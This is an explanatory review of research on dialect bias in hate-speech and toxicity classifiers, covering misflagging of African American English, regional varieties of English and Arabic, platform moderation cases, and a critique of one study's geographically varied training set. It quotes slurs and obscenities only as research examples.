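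Annotators committed to fighting racism don't necessarily produce better labels either. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled Waseem's dataset, and the classifier trained on it flagged AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned tweets. Of the workers who labelled the 2018 dataset, 48% were in Venezuela. Davidson and colleagues note that its builders did not check whether this affected the results, or whether the workers knew English well enough for the task.

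### Swear words, slurs and grammar

Linguists call the AAE pattern in "I saw his ass yesterday" the "ass camouflage construction". A classifier that had learned to treat "ass" as an insult would misflag such sentences even if AAE grammar had no effect on its predictions. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022), Harris, Halevy and colleagues tried to separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar. They trained two classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model, on tweets from the 2017 and 2018 datasets, and ran them on 50,000 AAE tweets.

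To test vocabulary, they took about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words or slurs and swapped those words for milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass" or "people" for "bitches". The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled 96.2% of the original tweets offensive and 64.1% of the edited ones. For the classifier trained on the 2018 dataset, "abusive" labels fell from 67.8% to 51.0% of tweets and "hateful" labels from 27.9% to 5.5%. Across all harmful labels, the swap removed about a third of the first classifier's flags and two-fifths of the second's.

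More than half of the reworded tweets therefore still got a harmful label, about twice the rate for the full set of 50,000. This is partly because the rewriting was imperfect. In a check of 50 tweets, it removed every swear word and kept the meaning in 78%. Some milder words may also have looked offensive to the classifiers, since "Brittany dry butt" fared no better than the original. But both classifiers also flagged "Nah you my man bruh", which contains nothing rude. Something else in the wording of these tweets, perhaps including other signs of AAE, raised their scores.

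In *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the word-swapping experiment and broadly confirmed the effect of swear words. They found that the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacements, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change.

To test the effect of grammar, Harris and colleagues searched the 50,000 tweets for phrases typical of four features of AAE grammar, such as habitual "he be" and the double negative "don't never". Depending on the feature, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled between 25.4% and 28.7% of the matching tweets offensive, compared with 28.5% of all 50,000. The other classifier's results also showed little difference.

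This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every tweet in the comparison was in AAE, so a penalty for AAE grammar in general would have raised all the figures alike. The phrase lists also include "gonna" and "wanna", which people use in many kinds of English, and the group with double negation had only 138 tweets. To rule out an effect of grammar, researchers would need matched sentences like those Multi-VALUE generates. Harris and colleagues recommend a direct comparison with standard English.

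Misflagging also depends on the type of rude word. Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck, a set of test sentences, to probe this kind of error. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems in the original 2021 test, two of them commercial, correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea." Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, cites earlier work in which Perspective made fewer kinds of error than off-the-shelf models but still performed poorly on reclaimed slurs.

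The apparent conflict between HateCheck and the word-swapping experiment, in which swearing had a large effect, is probably due to their different categories. HateCheck tests only whether classifiers can tell hateful sentences from non-hateful ones, while a classifier trained on the 2017 dataset is also designed to flag swearing that is merely offensive. The words that Harris and colleagues replaced also included slurs.

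No single word explains the whole pattern. Sap and colleagues removed tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated the correlation between AAE and each label. The correlations hardly changed, except that removing tweets with the "-a" form of the n-word lowered the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in the 2018 dataset from 0.14 to 0.05. This one reclaimed slur therefore accounted for most of the apparent link between AAE and hate in that dataset.

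### How much of the gap is error?

These numbers may not measure misflagging. The main studies used a model that estimates dialect from a tweet's words, and Davidson and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the words it associates with AAE are also the words that count as abuse in the training data. If so, the method would produce a gap by itself. Annotators also disagree about what is offensive, so a flag that contradicts their label may not be a mistake. And if one group swears more, a classifier that works as its builders intended will flag that group more. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They say that testing this would require deep knowledge of each community's norms.

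The survey data partly addresses the objection about inferred dialect, since those Twitter users stated their own race and the gap was still there, though it was smaller, at 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The word-based model may have inflated the larger figure. The smaller one is just as likely to understate the effect of dialect, because many African American users write some or all of their tweets in standard English.

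To account for differences in vocabulary, Davidson and colleagues separately compared tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word, which was 15 times as common in the AAE tweets, and tweets containing "bitch", which was about three times as common. Most of the gaps shrank. AAE tweets had been labelled "harassment" 1.4 times as often as white-aligned tweets, and this ratio fell to 1.1 with either word. Among tweets with the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset chose "hate speech" less often for AAE (57.8%) than for white-aligned English (64.5%) and chose "offensive" more often. One gap grew. Among tweets with "bitch", the classifier trained on the 2018 dataset labelled AAE "hateful" 2.7 times as often as white-aligned English.

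The classifiers trained on the 2017 and 2018 datasets gave one of the two harmful labels to at least 99% of tweets containing either word, whichever group had written them. The groups' matched tweets were therefore flagged at practically the same rate and differed only in which label they got. But if AAE speakers mostly use the n-word among friends and other writers more often use it as an insult, flagging every instance still produces many more mistakes for AAE speakers.

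The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset flagged 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. The two words appear in at most 3.95% of the AAE tweets and 0.65% of the white-aligned ones, so even if the classifier flagged every tweet with either word, they would account for at most 3.3 points, or about a quarter of the gap. The rest comes from tweets with neither word, for which Davidson and colleagues had no matched comparison. Other swear words must explain some of it, and the researchers suspect that innocuous features of AAE explain some too.

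In 2024, Resende and colleagues compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on YouTube comments, tweets and two sets of transcribed interviews, controlling statistically for parts of speech, categories of vocabulary and the overall meaning of each utterance. AAE expressions were still associated with worse scores in most of the tools. Differences in topic are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although such controls capture meaning only approximately.

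Harmless swearing may fit the "offensive" label, but if a site removes every post with that label, AAE speakers lose posts that attack nobody. The labels in the 2017 dataset can't show how often this would happen, because the annotators' judgement is itself in question. Researchers would need AAE posts labelled for abuse by people who know the dialect, and a comparison set of other posts labelled just as carefully.

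### Newer classifiers and language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the problem persists, but they do not update the 46% versus 9% comparison for a current model.

The study closest in design, *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), is a small one by a single independent researcher. Ghimire ran toxic-bert, a free toxicity classifier, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 white-aligned tweets. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the white-aligned ones. The average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for AAE, though still only 0.05. The classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire counted these flags as false positives by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which nobody checked, and did not adjust for swearing. The tweets date from 2013, and toxic-bert's own developers now recommend a newer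 model. The study is evidence that one old classifier scores AAE differently, but not that current systems do.

In the master's thesis *Language, Identity, and Bias*, Dees (2025) addressed the labelling problem by hand-labelling a set of AAE tweets. The classifiers tested did poorly on these tweets, with low F1 scores. The classifiers were older types, and the most recent was a compact version of BERT.

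Large language models may be better at taking the speaker into account. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) gave several models a hate-speech policy and simulated social media posts that varied the slurs and the user's apparent identity. The larger models' decisions came close to those of 1,854 human participants, though biases linked to users' demographics and to particular words remained. In a related experiment, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o's decisions reflected the norm that members of a group may use a slur that outsiders may not. Such a model could avoid some of the mistakes that a word-weighting classifier is bound to make, but this requires information about the speaker, and a moderation system often has only the text.

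*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems, with Perspective as a baseline, on real uses of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labeled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. None of the systems reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. The moderation systems were not clearly better than the general-purpose models.

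The two sets of findings are compatible because Davidson compared the models with a broad group of participants, whose own judgements of AAE may be wrong, while Chance and Chang compared them with people who know how the slurs are used. Their test covers only three slurs, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate for everyday posts in AAE, but it does show that newer models still misjudge reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang also conclude that adding definitions to a model's instructions can't give it the judgement of context that these cases require.

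## Are other regional varieties misread too?

Classifiers do misread regional varieties. The same system can flag harmless words from one country and miss that country's insults. The evidence is less direct than for African American English (AAE), because most of it comes from tests of single words or of sentences that a program has rewritten into dialect.

### Words from seven countries

In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) looked for words that Perspective misjudged in tweets from Ghana, India, Jamaica, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. They drew the words directly from 73 million tweets posted in 2018 and 2019. Most earlier studies had started from ready-made lists of sensitive words, which largely left out non-Western countries.

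For each country, they compared the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic with the rest and looked for words that were more common in the toxic group. A simple ratio would be unreliable for rare words, so their measure adds an expected count to each side and divides by the uncertainty. For two equally large groups of tweets it is roughly

*z* = ln[(*a* + *p*) / (*b* + *p*)] / √[1/(*a* + *p*) + 1/(*b* + *p*)]

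where *a* and *b* are the word's counts in the toxic and non-toxic tweets and *p* is the expected count. If *p* is 10, a word with counts of 300 and 100 gets a *z* of 9.3. A word with counts of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but gets only 0.4.

On its own, this step mostly finds swear words that people use everywhere. The researchers therefore compared the toxic-scored tweets across countries and kept only words that were unusually common in one country. The lists ranged from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India.

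A word can be on such a list without affecting the score. Jamaica's list included "pickney" (child) and "unnu" (you, plural), which may be there only because people use them in the same tweets as "bloodclaat", a strong Jamaican swear word. To find out which words changed the score by themselves, the researchers wrote 33 sentences containing the word "person", from "You are a person", which scored 0.11, to "Person sucks", which scored 0.89. They replaced "person" with each noun or name on the lists, recorded the new scores, and used a clustering program, which found four groups of words with similar effects.

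| Effect on the 33 sentences | Examples from India | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raises scores, most of all in the middle of the range | Muslim, Hindu, Christian, feminist | Harmless words that Perspective treats as toxic |
| Raises every score to a high level | bastards, scumbag, morons | Insults that it recognises |
| Raises low scores but has little effect on high ones | presstitute, bigot, murderer | Insults that it partly recognises |
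| Hardly changes any score | journalist, child, congi | Harmless words, and insults that it doesn't know |

"Presstitute" is an insult for journalists, and "congi" is a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party.

The errors on individual sentences could be large. "You are a Tamilian!", which refers to an ethnic group in southern India, scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A prayer for "those muslims suffering out there" scored 0.67, and the same prayer for "those people" scored 0.36. "Madarchod, let it go!", which begins with a Hindi obscenity, scored 0.10, but the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have held back the remark about Tamilians and published the Hindi obscenity.

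Most of the missed words are not hate speech in the stricter sense. "Madarchod" is a general obscenity, and "presstitute" and "congi" are insults aimed at a profession and a political party, not an ethnic or religious group. They still fit Perspective's broader category of toxicity, so missing them is an error.

To check their interpretation, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 people in each country and collected five ratings for each of 250 words. Indian raters found the words in the first row of the table no more offensive than those in the last, even though Perspective scored the two rows very differently. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Nigerian raters found the first row, which for Nigeria included "feminist", "africans" and "maggot", more offensive than the last and slightly more offensive than the third. An outsider judging which words were harmless in Nigeria would therefore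 have made some mistakes. The raters were not typical of their countries, and the researchers suspect that the Indian ones were disproportionately middle-class and upper-caste.

This is good evidence that Perspective misjudged particular words, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate, because nobody labelled the tweets. It also doesn't test dialect grammar, because all 33 sentences were in standard English and the second stage covered only nouns and names, which made up 77% of the words. Like other old audits of Perspective, the study's findings may not apply to later versions.

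The team also tried to remove the bias. They couldn't retrain Perspective, so they trained their own classifier on public comments and chose 120 words from their lists that it handled badly. It initially scored 0.88 on Borkan's measure of how reliably a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones containing these words. Deleting every training comment that contained one of the words lowered the score to 0.86, as did replacing the words with a blank marker. Further training on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each word raised it only to 0.90.

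The classifier still treated the words as toxic after deletion had removed them from its labelled training comments, so it had probably inherited the association from the general-purpose language model it was built on. Labelled examples therefore have to overcome what a model has already learned from other text. But the experiment added no comments from India, Nigeria or the other countries, so it doesn't show whether local examples would have worked better.

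### Language models and 60 varieties

Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested whole sentences in many more varieties. They started with English statements that people had already rated for toxicity, all about social groups, and produced versions in 60 varieties from ten groups of related varieties, including Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English and Finnish. A translation model produced the Arabic dialects. Multi-VALUE, the rule-based program by Ziems and colleagues, produced ten dialects of English, and a similar tool produced the Finnish ones. For Bengali, a speaker from Dhaka restated each sentence aloud in casual language, and a speech recogniser transcribed the recordings.

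The researchers then asked three fairly small language models to rate each sentence's toxicity from 1 to 5. They sorted the models' ratings and the human ones into three levels and counted how often the two matched. Here are some results for two of the models.

| Variety | Aya-23 | NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| African American English | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Indian English | 57.9% | 58.9% |
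| Nigerian English | 59.8% | 60.3% |
| Standard Arabic | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 51.1% | 54.5% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 49.4% | 51.4% |
| Standard Bengali | 46.3% | 60.9% |
| Dhaka Bengali | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Standard Latvian | 47.6% | 53.0% |
| East Latvian | 45.9% | 39.0% |

All three models matched human ratings most often in standard English, but the gaps were usually only a few points. NeMo had much larger gaps in Latvian and Finnish. Its accuracy was 53.7% in standard Finnish and between 36.9% and 43.9% in the Finnish dialects. But Aya-23 and Phi-3, the third model, both did better in North Mesopotamian Arabic than in Standard Arabic.

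The paper summarises these gaps as "dialectal consistency", which is 100% minus the average difference in accuracy between the standard variety and each dialect. Aya-23's accuracy in the ten English dialects differed from its accuracy in standard English by 2.3 points on average, so its consistency for English is 97.7%. This doesn't mean that it gave 97.7% of sentences the same rating in dialect as in standard English. A model that rated 60 of 100 sentences correctly in standard English, and a different set of 60 correctly in dialect, would have 100% consistency.

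The measure also cannot detect misflagging. Accuracy falls whether a model rates a harmless sentence too high or a hateful one too low, so a gap of four points could mean more false positives, more missed abuse or both. A model could also be highly consistent because it was equally inaccurate on every variety. Across all varieties, the three models matched the human ratings only about half the time.

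Some of the gap may also come from the rewriting. NeMo's accuracy fell by 4.8 points for Australian English and 4.1 for AAE, which is not what one would expect if the model were reacting mainly to stigmatised speech. Multi-VALUE's Indian English is also unreliable, so a model could misclassify sentences that no Indian would write. NeMo's Bengali figures rest on fewer sentences because it often failed to return its rating in the required format.

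### Changing only the dialect

A more direct approach is to compare how a classifier labels two versions of the same text. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with three large language models and a smaller one. For each of five linguistic identities, they either added a phrase stating the speaker's identity or worked features of the dialect into the text. They then counted how often the model's label changed between hateful and not hateful.

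Dialect features changed the label more often than a stated identity did. The rate differed between identities, and larger models changed their labels less often. This suggests that a larger model could reduce the problem somewhat, though screening every post with one would cost more.

The overall rate of label changes doesn't measure misflagging, because a change can produce a false positive or cause abuse to be missed. Some changes may even be correct, since dialect can suggest that the speaker is using a reclaimed slur.

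Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They studied filters that screen requests to image generators for hate, sexual, violent and other unsafe content. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to rewrite 2,400 harmless requests and 2,216 harmful ones in five dialects of English. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged the harmless requests at very different rates in the four dialects shown here.

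| Version of the harmless requests | Flagged by NSFW-T |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% |
| African American English | 32.4% |
| Indian English | 15.7% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% |

A request for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in an AAE version with "them wrinkled sheets" and light "comin' through da window". Neither version contained anything rude.

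The researchers also checked whether the filters were just reacting to unusual text. They added random typing errors to the standard requests until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, according to a model that measures similarity of meaning. The typing errors didn't reproduce the effect of dialect, and the two effects differed by up to 28 percentage points. NSFW-T was therefore responding to something in Chicano English and AAE besides unfamiliar-looking words.

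OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite error, so its main risk for Jamaican speakers is that it misses abuse. In standard English, it flagged only 0.2% of harmless requests but caught only 30.0% of harmful ones. Its detection rate fell by 3.1 percentage points for AAE and 4.6 for Jamaican English.

These requests may exaggerate some features of the dialects. Kim and colleagues had another language model translate them back into standard English and found that their meaning and toxicity had hardly changed. This shows that the rewriting preserved the content, but not that a Jamaican or Chicano speaker would phrase a request that way. Kim and colleagues then removed the penalty by retraining NSFW-T on equal shares of the six varieties, but this result has the same limitation because GPT-5.4 had written the dialect requests for both training and testing.

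### When platforms get a variety wrong

Real moderation cases avoid the problem of artificial dialect, but it's hard to tell how much of the error in them is due to dialect. The best-known case concerns Palestinian Arabic. After the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned a review from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user.

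BSR concluded that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and because the training labels came from reviewers who sometimes lacked the linguistic and cultural knowledge to judge it. Meta may also have failed to send posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. When a reviewer wrongly removes a post, the mistake also becomes a training example for the classifier.

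This explanation is plausible, but BSR published no error rates by dialect and recommended that Meta investigate further. Several other causes were unrelated to dialect. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Its rules against praising designated terrorist organisations affected Palestinians more, partly because Hamas governed Gaza. A contractor's employee, working from an American sanctions list that named the "Al Aqsa Brigade", also blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which many people were using for one of Islam's holiest mosques. Meta also missed abuse, including Arabic-language incitement against Israelis, and BSR found that missed abuse was the larger problem in Hebrew.

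BSR recommended that Meta send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect and consider separate classifiers for individual dialects. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reports that it launched a system in November 2024 to identify a post's dialect and give priority to moderators likely to understand it. The company expects fewer errors but gives no figures from before or after the change. Better human review would help most where a person sees the post before Meta removes it.

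The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a case from Kenya in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025). In early 2025, a Facebook user dismissed a politician's statement as meant for "tugeges", a Kikuyu word derived from a verb meaning "to stare in puzzlement". Meta had added the word to its list of slurs in January 2024 as an insult to Kikuyu people. An automated system removed the comment because of the word and gave the user a strike, and a human moderator rejected the appeal.

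Many Kenyans were by then using the word for anyone who voted out of blind loyalty, whatever their ethnicity. Meta took it off the list after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after the user posted it. The Board ruled that Meta had suppressed political speech. But Kenya's official commission on social cohesion had warned in June 2024 that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people".

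The Kenyan error came from a word list, but a trained classifier could make the same mistake if its training examples were out of date. Training on text from the right country is not enough if a word's meaning has changed since people labelled the text. Meta planned to keep automatic detection and removal running in Kenya until after the 2027 elections, even though it had reduced automation for hateful posts elsewhere.

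A third case shows that a platform can misjudge a word even when its rules allow the use in question. In *Reclaiming Arabic Words*, the Oversight Board examined an Instagram post that Meta had removed twice for containing Arabic slurs. Meta lets people use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, and the Board called the removal a clear error. The Board also warned that Meta couldn't make good lists of slurs without regular advice from the targeted minorities in each country.

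### Dialect as a whole, or particular words?

Classifiers don't penalise everything unfamiliar, and speakers of poorly covered varieties often get fewer false positives than other speakers. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, unfamiliar insults left Perspective's scores almost unchanged. NSFW-T flagged harmless requests less often in Jamaican English than in standard English.

Sabadin and colleagues found the same thing with an unfamiliar spelling. Their Hindi sentences were written in the Latin alphabet, which many Indians use online, instead of the usual Hindi script. The larger of two versions of Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, wrongly flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi sentences and 26.2% of the harmless English ones. It missed 77.1% of the implicit hate in Hindi and 8.6% in English. The harmless sentences were designed to resemble hate speech, so the false-positive rates for ordinary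 posts would be lower. A simple keyword list matched nothing in the Hindi, so it produced no false positives but also detected no hate. In English, it flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences, partly because it treated words such as "gay" and "black" as signs of abuse.

The evidence suggests that misflagging of regional varieties comes more from particular words than from a general penalty on dialect. The words most at risk are names of religious and ethnic groups, reclaimed slurs, and political terms whose meaning varies from place to place. This conclusion is tentative because none of these studies took ordinary posts in, say, Jamaican or Nigerian English, had local speakers label them, and compared the false-positive rate with that for standard English at an equal miss rate. Researchers have also tested vocabulary much more thoroughly than grammar.

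AAE and Chicano English look different, at least for NSFW-T, which reacted to spelling and phrasing in requests with no offensive words. This may be because its training data contained enough text resembling these two American dialects for it to associate them with unsafe content, but too little Jamaican English to form that link. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit the evidence that hate-speech datasets contain too much abusive AAE. It would also mean that adding mostly abusive text from a new place could create a penalty where none existed. A geographically diverse training set therefore needs plenty of legitimate speech from each place, including harmless posts that contain the words most likely to mislead a classifier.

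## How was a spatially diverse training set built?

Most hate-speech datasets draw on a handful of countries. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) surveyed 75 datasets in eight languages and used geotags and profile locations to infer where the users who posted the English, Arabic and Spanish tweets lived. Most users in the English data were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Users in Jordan dominated the Arabic data, and users in Chile and Spain dominated the Spanish data. India, Nigeria and Pakistan had a smaller share of the English data than of the world's English speakers. The exact shares are uncertain because the survey could locate users for only 8% of the posts in the English datasets.

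Part of the skew comes from Twitter, whose users are concentrated in certain countries. For English, countries' shares of the datasets correlated at 0.99 with their shares of Twitter users. The correlation was only 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic, largely because some dataset builders had deliberately chosen a country. For example, the largest Arabic dataset sampled users in Jordan, and one Spanish dataset searched for Chilean words. Builders of English datasets almost never mentioned a country, and none documented where both the text and the annotators came from.

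This skew can cause both kinds of error. "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain, so a classifier trained on British tweets could easily misflag Pakistani ones. It might also miss attacks on the Fulani, an ethnic group often targeted in Nigeria but not in Britain or the United States.

Poor documentation is also common in language datasets outside hate speech. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,462 records of language datasets of all kinds and found that only 18.2% had explicit evidence of the country represented. The United States, the United Kingdom and India made up about half of the English records with such evidence.

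In *Race, Ethnicity and National Origin-Based Discrimination in Social Media and Hate Crimes*, Relia, Li and colleagues (2019) set out to build a more varied training set, but only within the United States. They wanted to measure racial and ethnic discrimination on Twitter in 100 cities and compare it with hate crimes there. They also wanted a classifier that could handle local terms, though misflagging was not their subject.

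The "discrimination" category covers both targeted discrimination, meaning text that attacks or demeans people for their race, ethnicity or national origin, and self-narration, in which someone describes discrimination they suffered or witnessed. The classifier detected both together, and a rule based on pronouns then separated them.

### Choosing cities and keywords

The full collection held 532 million tweets posted in the 100 cities between 2011 and 2016. Relia and colleagues took them from Twitter's 1% sample of public tweets and assigned each one to a city using its attached place name. The cities covered all 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., and ranged from New York to Castleton, Vermont.

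The training set used only tweets from the 11 cities with the most reported hate crimes of any kind. These cities had produced 245 million of the tweets, more than the next 39 cities combined, and included at least two in each of the four Census Bureau regions. They are reasonably well spread across the country, but they are not a sample of American dialects. The ranking favours large cities, and no training tweets came from small towns or rural areas. The ranking also depends on how thoroughly the police record hate crimes. Phoenix, which had the most racially motivated hate crimes, has a special unit for bias crimes that most major cities lack.

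The keywords came from Hatebase, the crowdsourced list that Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues had also used for their 2017 dataset. Relia and colleagues kept English terms with more than ten "sightings" (recorded uses with a known time and place). They dropped words that people mostly use harmlessly, such as "Oreo" and "pancake".

Both filters save annotators' time, but both have drawbacks. Requiring a minimum number of sightings removes rare terms, likely including slurs known only in one city. Dropping "Oreo" removes a convenient source of hard negatives, which are legitimate examples that look like abuse. A keyword search also misses hate speech that uses none of the listed words, as *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) points out. Searching more cities with the same national list doesn't solve this problem.

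Researchers can no longer repeat the search in the same way because Hatebase retired in 2022 and stopped supporting the interface that let other programs query it. People can still browse its archive.

### From 73 million tweets to 1,988

Relia and colleagues picked one week at random from each of the six years and searched all the American tweets they had from those weeks. The number of usable tweets fell quickly.

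| Step | Tweets remaining |
|---|---|
| American tweets from the six weeks | 73.42 million |
| Containing a hate-speech keyword | 333,505 |
| Posted in the 11 cities | 21,490 |
| Containing a keyword about ethnicity or nationality | 1,723 |
| After adding tweets for 2016 and Kansas City | 1,988 |

In the last step, the researchers filled two gaps. The chosen week of 2016 had produced only 37 tweets, so they added 200 from other weeks of that year. The low count was probably due to new measures against abuse that Twitter had announced in December 2015. Kansas City, Missouri, had no tweets for 2011 or 2016, so they collected more from there across all six years, apparently 65 in total.

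This gives an average of about 30 tweets per city per year, or 181 per city, which is too few to cover local language well. If an expression appears in one of every 200 keyword tweets from a city, there is a 40% chance that a sample of 181 won't contain it. If it does appear, the classifier will have only an example or two to learn from. Using a single week per year adds to the problem, since one local news story can dominate a week.

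### Labelling the tweets

At least two workers on Figure Eight, an online labelling service formerly called CrowdFlower, judged each of the 1,988 tweets. Each worker had to score at least 80% on five test questions. They saw only the text and decided whether it was directed against a person, property or society and motivated at least partly by bias over race, ethnicity or national origin. The average confidence score, which measures agreement and gives more weight to reliable workers, was 0.92 out of 1. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves.

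The workers labelled 1,698 of the tweets, or 85%, as discrimination. That is high for a keyword search. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* also used Hatebase terms, but only 5% of its tweets were labelled hate speech.

The two figures measure different things. The 2017 dataset had a separate "offensive" label and covered all kinds of hate-speech terms. Relia and colleagues searched only for terms about ethnicity and nationality, and their category included accounts of discrimination.

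The broader category can't explain the whole difference, however. *Socio-spatial Self-organizing Maps* (Relia, Akbari and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of New York, also counted both racist messages and experiences of racism, but its annotators accepted only 2,040 of 3,868 keyword tweets, or 53%. The two studies used different keywords, which may account for the rest. The 2019 instructions may also have encouraged workers to say yes, since they described the task as being about tweets that discuss discrimination.

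High agreement between workers doesn't rule out shared mistakes about a dialect. Sap and colleagues had found that people judged African American English (AAE) more harshly when nobody told them what dialect it was, and the Figure Eight workers had no such information.

The reclaimed "-a" spelling of the n-word is a particular concern. In 2018, Relia and colleagues left it out of their keywords because people use it differently from the "-er" spelling. The 2019 paper mentions the same worry about colloquial uses but doesn't list all its keywords. If the keywords included the "-a" spelling, workers decided without any context whether each use was discriminatory. If they didn't, tweets containing it could enter the training set as ordinary harmless text, which would probably reduce misflagging of AAE.

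### Adding harmless tweets

The researchers next added 14,012 tweets, spread equally over the 11 cities and six years, that contained none of the discrimination keywords. They counted all of these as "no discrimination". This brought the training set to 16,000 tweets, of which 10.6% counted as discrimination, similar to the proportion in earlier work.

| | Labelled "discrimination" | Labelled "no discrimination" |
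|---|---|---|
| Contains a keyword | 1,698 | 290 |
| Contains no keyword | 0 | 14,012 |

These added tweets are the most geographically varied part of the dataset. Each city has more than 1,200 of them, seven times as many as the keyword tweets, and they include examples of how people there write about ordinary things. A harmless local word therefore has a fair chance of appearing in harmless tweets, which should make the classifier less likely to treat it as a sign of abuse.

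But the method also makes a tweet's label depend almost entirely on whether it contains a keyword. Tweets with a keyword are labeled discrimination 85% of the time, while those without one are always labeled harmless. This includes a tweet that says "my boss told me to go back to my own country", which the study's definition counts as discrimination because it is self-narration.

### Training and scoring the classifier

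Relia and colleagues reused their 2018 study's classifier, a small neural network that represents every word and every phrase of up to six words as a list of numbers, adjusted during training. To score a tweet, the classifier averages the lists for the tweet's words and phrases and converts the average into a probability. The researchers set the threshold at 0.623, which they judged to give the best balance between precision and recall (the share of discrimination tweets caught).

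They tested it by tenfold cross-validation. This means splitting the data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, then repeating the process until each part has served as the test. The F1 score was 0.85, calculated as follows:

F1 = 2 × true flags / (2 × true flags + wrong flags + missed tweets)

The AUC was 0.89. This is the probability that a randomly chosen discrimination tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1.

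To improve these results, they used active learning, which means choosing new training examples that are hard to classify. They ran the classifier on 10,000 random tweets from the 11 cities, labelled those that scored just above or below the threshold, added them to the training data and retrained it. They stopped when performance no longer improved. This added 1,000 tweets, 289 discriminatory and 711 not, and raised F1 to 0.86 and AUC to 0.90. The final training set had 17,000 tweets.

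On the initial data, simply flagging every tweet that contained a listed keyword would have beaten these scores. This method would catch all 1,698 discrimination tweets and wrongly flag 290 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.92 (3,396 / 3,686) and an AUC of 0.99. It has this advantage only because the researchers used the same keywords to build the dataset, and it would do much worse on discrimination expressed in other words. Still, since keyword matching alone would score higher, an F1 of 0.86 is poor evidence that the classifier had learned to interpret context or local language.

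The scores would also be lower on ordinary Twitter traffic, where abuse is much rarer than the 11.7% in the final training set. If the classifier's precision and recall were both 0.86, it would have wrongly flagged about 278 of the 15,013 harmless tweets, a false-positive rate of 1.9%. With the same error rates, only about a quarter of its flags would be right at the 0.7% base rate that Tonneau and colleagues found in HateDay.

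The true figure might be better, because random tweets include fewer difficult cases than the training set does. It might also be worse, because the 0.7% base rate covers all kinds of hate, and discrimination by race or nationality is only part of that.

### Were eleven cities enough?

Relia and colleagues wanted to use the classifier in all 100 cities, so they checked whether the training data from 11 of them was representative. They compared how often people in the 11 cities and in the other 89 used the 20 words and phrases that most strongly predicted discrimination. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, or 0.84 for the whole keyword list. They also found no significant change in the use of the top terms from one year to the next, and concluded that the 11 cities were sufficient.

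The 20 terms came from a classifier trained on the 11 cities, so this comparison can show that people elsewhere also use those terms, but it can't detect terms that people use only elsewhere. The correlation could still be 0.87 if each of the other 89 cities had its own slur that was missing from both Hatebase and the training data.

In a second analysis, the researchers looked for differences between cities by listing the ten most predictive terms in each of the 21 cities with the most racially motivated hate crimes. The lists had 210 places in total but contained only 23 different terms. Three terms were on every list: a phrase with the n-word, "white trash" and "most racist person". Another three were each on only one list, two of them on Seattle's and the third, "insane redskin trash", on Washington, D.C.'s.

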